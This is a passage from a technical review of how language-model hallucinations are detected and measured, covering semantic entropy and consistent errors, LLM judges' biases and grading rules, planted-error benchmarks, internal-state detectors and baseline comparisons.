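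Pawar and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers for which all the samples fell into one group. It ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. The 99% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because those texts contain similar names and nearby numbers that embeddings easily confuse.

Two related studies looked only at errors on questions whose answers the models knew. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models were highly certain in 10% to 40% of these errors, and *HACK* (2025) found 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Models also gave many correct answers with low certainty.

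The number of samples also affects the count. If a model gives the same wrong date with probability 0.9 each time, five samples will all give that date 59% of the time, ten samples 35% and fifteen samples 21%. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, also makes agreement less likely. Alansari and Luqman warn that consistency methods depend heavily on how the samples are drawn.

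In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent only if the model's most likely answer was wrong and fifteen samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Among nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. It is unknown whether this continues in the much larger models of 2026.

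Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately, with four models and two question sets:

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Classifier on the model's internal values | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of consistent errors. The researchers selected errors whose samples all agreed, so their entropy is 0 or close to it. No true answer can score below 0, so these errors can at best tie with true answers, which limits the AUROC to about 0.5. The other two rows are more informative because neither detector compares samples. Both still did worse on consistent errors, so these errors are harder to detect even without comparing samples.

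### What the method was meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues anticipated this objection. They state that semantic entropy doesn't address systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data or faulty reasoning, and argue that these have different causes and need different remedies. On that view, a method designed to detect arbitrary answers hasn't failed if it misses a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

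The reply is fair to the method, but it doesn't help someone who uses semantic entropy as a general hallucination score. They will be reassured by a score of 0, which means only that the sampled answers agree in meaning. Relying on that score will become less safe if consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors as models improve.

More samples from the same model can't reveal an error it makes consistently, but a second model might. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors. This suggests that most consistent errors don't come from misconceptions widespread in the training text, because two models trained on similar text would share more of those. The overlap may also be low because Llama is the larger model and knew more of the answers.

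Tan and colleagues used this difference to train a classifier on a second model's internal values, much like the proxy detectors tested on RAGTruth. Combining it with the original model's classifier raised the AUROC on consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. In another test, on science questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B with Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, the combination scored 0.879 and the second model's classifier alone scored 0.874. A developer could therefore use the second model's classifier alone to check a commercial model whose internals are closed, given enough labelled answers to train it.

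## How reliable is a language model as a grader of truth?

One language model may get a fact right that another got wrong, so developers often have one model grade another's answers. Janiak and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge to label the answers on which they tested other detectors. It matched human labels far better than ROUGE-L did, but in Sinha's tests it missed a third of HaluEval's false answers.

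### Three grading tasks

A language model can grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, checking it against a source text, or relying on what the model learned in training. These tasks need different abilities, so a model that does well at one may do badly at another.

Suppose a grading prompt contains the question "When did Marie Curie win the chemistry prize?", the reference answer "1911" and a model's response. It asks the judge to choose one of three labels:

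- *Correct* if the response gives the reference answer and nothing in it contradicts that answer.
- *Incorrect* if anything in the response contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge.
- *Not attempted* if the response neither gives nor contradicts the reference answer.

"She won it in 1911" counts as correct, "I think it was 1913" as incorrect, and "I'm not sure" as not attempted. For other responses, the right verdict depends on the task. In the table, the source text is "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry."

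| Response | Compared with the reference | Checked against the source | Judged from knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1911, for discovering polonium and radium. | Correct | Partly unsupported | True |
| In 1911, jointly with her husband. | Correct | Partly unsupported | False |
| In the 1910s. | Not attempted | Supported | True but vague |

A judge needs the least knowledge when it compares an answer with a reference. But it passes the false claim about her husband, because the reference contains only a year. The judge also repeats any mistake in the reference, so if the year were misprinted as "1912", it would mark every correct answer wrong.

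A language model that judges whether a source supports an answer has to set aside facts learned in training. It may mark a claim about the discovery of radium as supported because the claim is true, even though the source doesn't mention it. It may also reject an answer that accurately repeats a mistake in the source.

A judge that relies on its own knowledge can catch the false claim about the husband only if it has learned that Marie Curie won the prize alone. If it has learned the misconception behind an answer, it will approve the answer. Splitting a long answer into claims doesn't avoid these problems, because the judge still has to do one of the three tasks for each claim.

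### When true additions count as errors

A short reference leaves out most of what a good answer might add, so the judge needs a rule for additions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared two rules:

- Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support any of its claims.
- Under the factuality rule, an answer is a hallucination if any claim contradicts the reference, or if any specific detail, such as a name or date, is false.

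Suppose the question is "What colour is the sky on a clear day?" and the reference answer is "Blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule. The two rules agree on a plain "Blue", on a wrong colour, and on "Blue" followed by a false detail.

The researchers took 300 questions from three public datasets and collected answers from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. One person labelled all 900 answers by the factuality rule, looking up details that the reference didn't settle, and marked 401 as hallucinations. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them (kappa 0.808).

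Seven judges then graded the same answers with prompts based on each rule. The table combines the published error counts for the three answering models. "True" here means the person found no hallucination.

| Judge | True answers flagged, faithfulness rule | True answers flagged, factuality rule | False answers missed, faithfulness rule | False answers missed, factuality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
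| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 13% | 12% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36% | 10% | 15% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 19% | 12% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 5% | 27% | 65% |

The factuality rule reduced false alarms for every judge, but every judge also missed more hallucinations. This is partly because a judge that flags most answers rarely misses a false one. The rule also requires the judge to decide whether anything the answer adds to the reference is false. The prompt supplies no other evidence, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

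GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the same 900 answers as hallucinations under the faithfulness rule and 48% under the factuality rule, compared with 45% in the human labels. Under the faithfulness rule, it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. Its kappa with the human labels was only 0.02 under that rule, but 0.62 under the factuality rule.

The faithfulness rule can also exaggerate differences between models. Human labelers marked 51% of Mistral's answers and 45% of Llama's as hallucinated, while GPT-5-mini, applying the faithfulness rule, marked 89% and 67%. Much of the wider gap is probably due to Mistral's longer answers, which had more room for additions.

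Two further experiments support this explanation. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers, the share of true answers flagged under the faithfulness rule fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also wrote a short and a long prompt for each rule and gave all four to GPT-5-mini. With the short prompts, changing the rule from faithfulness to factuality raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71. A longer prompt with a step-by-step decision tree raised it only to 0.74. This is good evidence that an explicit rubric helps, even if it is brief.

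Even a more capable judge needs a clear rule. Under the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 flagged far more true answers as hallucinations than Claude Opus 4.7 did, perhaps because it followed the instructions more literally. The prompt defined any unsupported claim as a hallucination and forbade outside knowledge, so GPT-5.4's "false alarms" are errors only if the aim is to measure factuality.

All seven judges passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with extra true information. But Llama 3 8B, a small model, then missed 65% of the false answers in the main test, so passing a few easy cases is weak evidence that a judge will work well.

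Under the factuality rule, the three best judges also disagreed with the person more often on long answers. They disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Their results on short answers therefore probably overstate how well they would grade a biography.

### Finding one wrong word in a scientific answer

Judging from knowledge is especially hard when the error is small and the subject is specialised. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReFACT* with 1,001 answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit. They chose highly rated answers of 500 to 1,000 characters and used the language model Gemma 2 27B to plant an error in each.

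In 527 answers, the model negated a sentence, for example by changing "a very small chance" of a copying error in DNA to "no chance". In the other 474, it replaced a term, for example "your DNA" with "your RNA". An entailment model filtered out replacements that were synonyms.

People then checked that each altered answer was coherent, relevant and false. In one batch of 400, 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements passed. Three annotators who checked the same 100 answers agreed 72.56% of the time, not corrected for chance. They already knew what the model had changed, so their agreement doesn't measure how well people can find such errors. Wang and colleagues don't report how well people do at that task, so it is hard to know how far the judges fall short of an expert.

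The judges saw a question and one answer, without a reference, and decided whether the answer was entirely correct. GPT-4o was 67% accurate, with an F1 of 0.67. About half of the answers contained a planted error, so flagging every answer would give the same F1 but an accuracy of only 50%. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, 0.73, but it flagged about 55% of the sound answers, judging by its precision and recall. Gemma 3 27B had the highest accuracy, 71%, but the planted errors came from an older Gemma model, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. The study didn't test this.

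A judge can also reject an answer for the wrong reason. When the prompt stated that an answer contained an error, GPT-4o located the error in 66% of cases where it was a negated sentence and 47% where it was a replaced term. Of 5,826 wrong guesses by seven open-weight judges, 61% pointed to text unrelated to the error, often a prominent technical term.

The paper concludes that larger models don't solve this problem, because unrelated guesses made up 67% of the wrong guesses from a model with 1 billion parameters and still 61% from one with 70 billion. But larger models made fewer wrong guesses overall. Between those two model sizes, the share of negated sentences that Llama found rose from 0% to 69%. For replaced terms, it rose only from 8% to 13%, so the conclusion fits that kind of error better.

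Prompting Gemma 3 27B with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.64. When a judge lacks the relevant fact, evidence helps more than instructions do.

### Comparing two answers

In a second test, the judges received the original and altered answers side by side and had to choose the correct one. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.53, down from 0.67 on single answers. The drop seems paradoxical, because the side-by-side format gives the judge more information, including the fact that exactly one answer is wrong.

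Accuracy fell less, from 67% to 60%, and is probably the fairer comparison. If each pair contains one false answer, every wrong choice produces one miss and one false alarm, so the F1 for detecting false answers should equal the accuracy. The reported F1 is 0.53, so it must have been calculated differently, perhaps as an average over the two positions where the correct answer could appear.

A preference for one position would explain the figures. Suppose the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs, and a judge picks the first answer whenever it is correct and in 80% of the pairs where it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then 60%, and its F1 averaged over the two positions is 0.52, almost the same as GPT-4o's. The published results don't show how often GPT-4o chose each position, so this explanation is a guess.

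Even so, the comparison made GPT-4o worse. Suppose it had graded both answers separately, and a coin toss had decided whenever they got the same label. The share of pairs in which this method picks the correct answer is

(share of altered answers flagged + share of original answers passed) ÷ 2

GPT-4o is right about 67% of the time when it grades answers one at a time, 7 percentage points better than when it compares answers directly. Gemma 3 12B did better at comparing, with about 71% of pairs right but only 65% of single answers.

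Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias directly in 21 judges from nine companies. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without a preference for either position should choose the first answer half of the time:

position bias = size of the difference between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first answer

Position bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. It was highest for Qwen 3 8B, at 0.192, which means that one position won about 69% of its verdicts.

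A language model can have a low average position bias and still give inconsistent verdicts, because a preference for the first answer in some pairs can cancel a preference for the second in others. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4o mini had a bias of only 0.047 but changed 12.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better, it changed 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

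The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Norman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which correcting for position raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. That is good evidence that swapping the order makes verdicts more stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. When the aim is to measure hallucination rather than to choose the better answer, the judge can grade each answer separately, which avoids position bias.

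### Judges that repeat their mistakes

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. For example, one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, but when the researchers repeated the same evaluation, its agreement with itself was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. High consistency is unsurprising because the researchers ran all the judges at temperature 0.

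Raw agreement with people can mislead as well. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human preferences in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. That can't be the whole explanation. With chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives

(0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The percentages exclude pairs that people rated as ties, but the kappas apparently include them, which probably explains much of the rest.

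The choice of benchmark can also change which judge looks best. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Rankings shift partly because MT-Bench scores fall in a narrow range, so tiny differences can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

JudgeBench is the more relevant test for a grader of truth, because its labels record correctness rather than preference. Newer judges did much better on it, with a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some judges' scores may understate their ability, because the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4. GPT-4o's results on the planted scientific errors may therefore understate what 2026 judges can do. But JudgeBench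 covers mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, so a high score there doesn't show that a judge would notice a swapped scientific term.

### Length and hedges

If a judge prefers longer answers, length affects the hallucination score again. In the same study of 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. A correlation of that size accounts for about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts, compared with the 2023 estimates of 20% to 40% cited in the study.

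Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a larger effect when they added harmless padding to answers. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for MiniMax models. The two studies used different measures and mostly different judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But adding padding tests for verbosity bias more directly, because it changes an answer's length without changing its useful content.

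The near-zero correlation is also surprising given what people prefer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes from surface features alone. A judge that often agrees with those votes will probably favour some of the same features, though length is only one of them. It would therefore be premature to stop testing judges for a preference for longer answers.

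Grading instructions can affect how a judge scores hedged answers. Under the factuality prompt with a decision tree, refusals and expressions of uncertainty don't count as hallucinations. But the judge must first check whether the answer conflicts with the reference, so the wrong answer "I think it was 1913" should still count as an error. If the judge checked for uncertainty first, "I think" could excuse the wrong date, as it would under *HalluScore*'s labelling rules.

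A judge may also miss hedges that do matter. Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges detected small edits that made a scientific claim go further than its evidence. For example, changing "may improve" to "improves" removes a hedge, and changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" widens the claim. Three people checked whether each edit made the sentence claim more. The researchers then collected graded scores from the judges and set thresholds so that at least 90% of harmless edits, such as formatting changes, left the verdict unchanged.

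At those thresholds, the judges changed their verdicts for 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. They responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but to only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

This study measured overstatement rather than falsehood, so it doesn't show whether judges mark down true answers for being cautious. It does suggest that a judge can be largely unaffected by formatting and still miss a change in meaning. A rubric that defines how to treat hedges might help, but the study didn't test one.

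### Replacing the judge

Newer or larger models aren't always better judges. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax's M2 series on four datasets. Increasing Qwen3 from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. That step also helped on a sample of human preferences. No other step from one model to the next made a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. On PandaLM, another set of comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% compared with 77.9%).

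If a developer changes the judge, a model's measured hallucination rate can change even though its answers haven't. In the study of 900 answers, the rate under the same factuality rule would have been 19% with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 48% with GPT-5.4. Grading a shared set of old answers with both judges would reveal the difference. Keeping the old judge avoids a sudden change in the score but preserves that judge's mistakes.

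Judges may favour answers from related models or share those models' misconceptions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the risks of using judges in medicine. Two judges graded their own answers among the 900, which allows a small check. Under the factuality rule, Gemma 2 9B missed 33% of its own hallucinations, compared with 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. Llama 3 8B missed 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's.

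Neither judge was most lenient towards its own answers. But the answers also differed in length and difficulty, and Valjakka and colleagues don't draw conclusions from these cases. It is still sensible to use a judge from another model family and to hide which model wrote each answer, though hiding the name can't remove a misconception that the judge shares with that model.

### Asking several judges

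A majority vote helps if the judges make different mistakes. If each of five votes is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In practice, a judge that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again, so repeated votes from the same judge are not independent.

Yang and colleagues account for this by letting the probability that a vote is right vary by question. With independent errors, this probability is 80% for every question in the example. With strongly correlated errors, it is close to 100% for most questions and close to 0% for the rest, so extra votes rarely change the result. If the correlation is 0.7, their formula puts the accuracy of a five-vote majority at about 81%, compared with 80% for a single vote.

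The measured correlations on LLMBar were close to this level or higher, ranging from 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions that allowed for correlation came within 0.02 of the actual accuracy. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so using models from several companies didn't make the votes independent.

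Debate between judges seemed to help much more, but using the stronger judge alone worked about as well. When Qwen3 4B debated with GLM-5.1, the stronger model, their accuracy rose by 24 percentage points between the first round and the last, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time. The program also counted unreadable replies in the first round as votes for the first answer and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the improvement may reflect better formatting in later rounds.

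### Evidence and human checks

Retrieval can give the judge a fact that none of the models knows, which voting can't do. In a review of 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, Li and colleagues list retrieval among the common additions. A judge given a clinical guideline, a drug reference or part of a patient's record can check a dose instead of recalling it. An outdated guideline or an irrelevant passage may still lead to a wrong verdict.

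The other studies' results are consistent with judges needing evidence, but they don't measure the effect of providing it. GPT-4o judged 67% of the scientific answers correctly without a reference. GPT-5.4 judged 86% of the 900 mostly shorter answers correctly when it had a reference and the factuality rule. The judges, answers and kinds of error all differed, so we can't attribute the 19-point gap to the reference. A fair test would give the same judge the same answers with and without evidence.

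Human checks are the most direct way to find out whether a judge applies the intended rule. In the healthcare studies that compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. In the study of 900 answers, Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly as reliable as a human on complete answers. Under the factuality rule, its kappa with the first annotator was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the second annotator on a smaller sample. On answers cut off by a length limit, the figures were 0.58 and 0.75. Because these answers were mostly long, an audit of short answers alone would have missed the judge's weakness on them.

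Human graders also need a clear rule. When three annotators reviewed explanations added to scientific sentences, one decided that 32 of 46 additions changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two found almost none that did. Chen and colleagues traced the disagreement to their own instructions, which didn't specify whether naming something more precisely counts as claiming more.

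## How can a hallucination score be tested before it is used?

A hallucination score can be tested by comparing it with labels that show which answers are false. The same test works for an LLM judge, an entailment model or a hedge counter. The steps, in order, are to settle on a definition of hallucination, label a random sample of answers by hand, report errors by type, compare the score with trivial baselines, and repeat the test on a new model.

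### Fixing the definition

The tester first decides whether a hallucination is a claim that contradicts the facts or one that a source doesn't support, whether a hedged wrong answer counts, and how to treat abstentions. It helps to write these rules down before anyone sees the scores, because a rule chosen afterwards can favour a particular detector.

The unit to be scored and the measure also need to be set. To see how much these choices matter when a detector marks the false words in an answer, Belikova and Rykov took 154 answers in which several people had marked the false text, and treated each person in turn as the detector. When the correct labels were the text that most of the others had marked, the average score was 0.29 for exact matches and 0.41 for a lenient measure, which accepts any mark lying wholly inside a labelled passage. When the labels included everything that at least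 one other person had marked, the exact-match score fell to 0.07 and the lenient score rose to 0.75. A detector that marks a single character in each false passage gets a perfect lenient score, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the lenient measure alongside a measure of overlap.

### Labelling a random sample

The test sample should come from the answers people will use the score on. To find more hallucinations for their dataset Trivia+, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. This saved their annotators time, but the filter would remove a wrong answer that matches the reference except for the date. The share of hallucinations in the dataset, 35%, therefore doesn't show how often the models make mistakes.

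The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends on the number of false answers in the sample, not the size of the whole sample. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, 200 random answers contain about 20 false ones. A detector that catches 5 of those 20 has a measured recall of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 49%. With 1,000 answers and 25 of 100 errors caught, the interval is 17% to 35%. A tester can save work by labelling every flagged answer and a random tenth of the rest, as long as each labelled answer from that tenth counts ten times.

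At least two people should independently label some of the same answers. Someone should also recheck a few of the labels they agree on, since two raters can make the same mistake, as happened when both raters marked the requests for clarification incorrect.

### Reporting errors by type

A detector's overall recall depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented names but only 10% of wrong dates. If invented names make up 80% of the errors and wrong dates the rest, its recall is 74%. If invented names make up only 20%, its recall is 26%.

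*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) had annotators sort the errors in every sentence of a summary into categories, then measured how well each metric captured each kind. A random sample may contain too few errors of each kind for this. If 100 false answers divide evenly among the six kinds of subtle error listed earlier, there are only about 17 of each. Testers can easily get more by planting errors in true answers, and they can also control how large those errors are.

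### Answers damaged in four steps

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, used planted errors to find out whether metrics can rank answers by how wrong they are. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions and made five versions of each reference answer:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference. This is version A0, which should still be true.
2. A program marks the phrases that carry facts and skips any that share words with the question.
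3. A language model ranks these phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top ones, for example the top 80%.
4. The program divides them into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important facts.
5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible falsehoods. Version A1 has one group changed and A4 has all four.

In an answer about American independence, A1 moves the date of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. A2 also changes the year to 1781, and by A4 the answer has the colonies breaking away from Spanish rule.

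The researchers then scored all 500 answers three ways. Six open-weight LLM judges compared each answer with the original reference and rated it from 1 to 5. RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, split the answer and the reference into claims, checked them against each other and calculated an F1 score. A cheaper variant used an open-weight model to split the text and an entailment model to check the claims.

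A good score should fall as the damage to an answer increases. Its Pearson correlation with the amount of damage is −1 if the score falls in a straight line, and its Kendall's tau is −1 if the score ranks every answer below the less damaged ones. Swapping the ranks of two neighbouring answers in a series of five would give a tau of −0.8.

| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
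| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| LLM judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting plus entailment | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Splitting plus entailment | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

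Every method detected the trend, and the claim-by-claim methods followed it best. Llama 3.3 70B is the fairest comparison because it appears both as a judge (−0.86) and as a splitter (−0.94). Even this comparison favours counting claims, because the program damages an answer one group of facts at a time, so the share of correct claims is close to what the test varies. The judges could also give only five ratings, which makes ties between neighbouring versions likely. The experiments date from 2025 and include no leading commercial judge, so they are weak evidence about the judges of 2026.

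The damage levels reflect how many facts were changed, whether or not those facts matter to the question. On the question of who breaks a tie in the US Senate, even the A3 answer correctly names the vice president, though it gets the constitutional article and several dates and numbers wrong. Another answer credits the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" to Henry Bishop but then describes how Foster composed it, so a judge could spot the error from the contradiction without knowing who wrote the song.

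Gharsallah and colleagues also had two evaluators compare 80 of the damaged answers with versions an expert had damaged by hand, without telling them which was which. In 82.5% of cases, neither version came out ahead. This suggests the program did about as well as the expert, but the evaluators agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.113).

### Detectors that read a model's internal values

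*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) also varied the size of an error. Geometric detectors use the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, or the attention between tokens. The study tested three such detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden score measures the volume that the lists span, matrix entropy measures how widely they spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

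Every answer was a number in a fixed sentence, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." The researchers created errors by adding a whole number to the correct answer, with larger numbers for more severe errors. The table gives the AUROC for small, medium and large errors.

| Questions | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.88, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.82, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.71, 0.80, 0.86 |
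| Years of historical events | 0.66, 0.66, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.70, 0.75 |
| Counting words | 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.52, 0.53, 0.53 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.65 |
| All three together | 0.56, 0.56, 0.57 | 0.55, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 |

The AUROC never fell as the errors got larger, so the detectors respond to error size. But they also had difficulty detecting small errors in dates, the kind that keyword scores miss. Mixing the subjects also reduced performance, because the scores differed more between subjects than between true and false answers. The figures somewhat overstate performance, since each is the best result from any of the model's 32 layers.

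Comparing each answer with nearby numbers can fix part of the mixing problem. Yeats and colleagues raised and lowered each answer by 1, 2 and 5, then measured how far the original stood out from these six neighbours. This raised the AUROC for small errors on the mixed questions to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and 0.89 for the attention score. The method requires finding the answer within the text and knowing what a similar wrong answer looks like, which is easier for a number than for a description.

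The detectors also responded to things other than errors. On the mixed questions, the hidden score was more sensitive to hedging than to the largest numerical errors, with an AUROC of 0.69 for answers with an added hedge such as "probably" and 0.57 for those errors. Its AUROC was 0.03 for replies that repeated the answer with conflicting numbers, so it nearly always ranked them as less suspicious than the correct answers. Matrix entropy caught all of these inconsistent replies.

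### What planted errors can show

If a detector that reads only the text misses a planted error such as "1913", it will also miss that error when a model writes the same sentence. A failure on planted errors is weaker evidence against detectors that read the model's internal values. Yeats and colleagues fed the wrong answers to the model and assumed that its internal values would resemble those behind its own mistakes. But a model that has learned a wrong date may process it much like a correct one.

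Catching errors planted for a test is weaker evidence that a score will catch natural ones. Creating errors by swapping answers between questions made a weak detector look almost perfect, and a trained detector with a nearly perfect score on HaluEval did far worse on errors from ordinary use. A detector trained on planted errors can still work on natural text, as *HalluPeer* showed with real peer reviews. *HalluPeer* also tested its detector on errors inserted by two other models. F1 generally changed by 0.05 or less, so the detector hadn't just learned patterns specific to the model that wrote its training errors.

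The labels on planted errors also need checking. Chen and colleagues point out that a model told to hallucinate may write something true, and that the answers meant to be true may contain hallucinations that nobody planted. Even if every label is correct, the tester chooses the number and kind of planted errors, so the results can't show how often a model is wrong or what share of its natural errors a detector would catch.

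Provoking models into making errors is a compromise. Belikova and Rykov give the example of PsiloQA, whose designers withheld the context needed to answer each question. The models made the resulting errors themselves, but errors caused by missing context are more common in the dataset than they would be in normal use.

### Comparing with trivial baselines

A detector should beat answer length, word overlap and the rule "flag everything" on the same answers. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the last of these matters. It tests six sets of metrics across 37 language models and four datasets. Five of the sets are based on word overlap, similarity between embeddings, a trained evaluator called UniEval, agreement between answers to generated questions, and classifiers, including an LLM judge and an entailment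 model called Critic. The sixth is an ensemble of several of the others.

In one set of 2,950 dialogue responses, about 83% were hallucinations. The table gives each metric's weighted F1, which is the average of its F1 for false responses and its F1 for true responses, weighted by the number of each.

| Metric | Responses flagged | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 2,950 | 0.75 |
| UniEval consistency | 2,949 | 0.75 |
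| Ensemble | 2,949 | 0.75 |
| Critic | 2,843 | 0.77 |
| LLM judge | 2,159 | 0.84 |

UniEval and the ensemble got a respectable-looking F1 of 0.75 by flagging all but one response. The paper still recommends the ensemble, which came second on average. On a similar dataset, flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.74. The judge got only 0.71 there, although it was the only one of the five methods that didn't give nearly every response the same label. AUROC would reveal the problem, because flagging every response gives 0.5 regardless of how many are false.

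The judge, GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4), had the best average agreement with the labels. Critic did well on dialogue data like its training data but had a weighted F1 of only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of HaluEval. These comparisons used existing responses from ChatGPT and four older models. Kulkarni and colleagues had no labels for the 37 models, so they instead examined whether scores improved with model size, training and the method of choosing words. Only the judge's scores consistently improved with model size, which most researchers would expect but which doesn't show how accurate the scores are.

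A more demanding baseline combines several surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier on features such as word overlap. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tested did worse on the hard summaries. Some of that drop is expected, because surface features are misleading in hard cases and even a good metric may give them some weight. But the older metrics did much worse, which suggests that they relied heavily on those features.

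They also made harmless edits, a useful counterpart to planted errors. Adding a random sentence from the source to a false summary often raised its score as much as correcting the error did. The exceptions were a GPT-4o mini judge, whose scores changed little when the sentence was added, and QuestEval, whose scores barely changed after either edit. But when the source itself contained a falsehood, the GPT-4o mini judge rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with a 0.2% rate of comparable errors when the source was accurate. Changing the source as well as the answer therefore tests whether a faithfulness judge relies on the source.

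### Correcting a reported rate

Once a tester knows a detector's recall and false positive rate, it may seem possible to correct the rate it reports. The detector flags some of the false answers and some of the true ones:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

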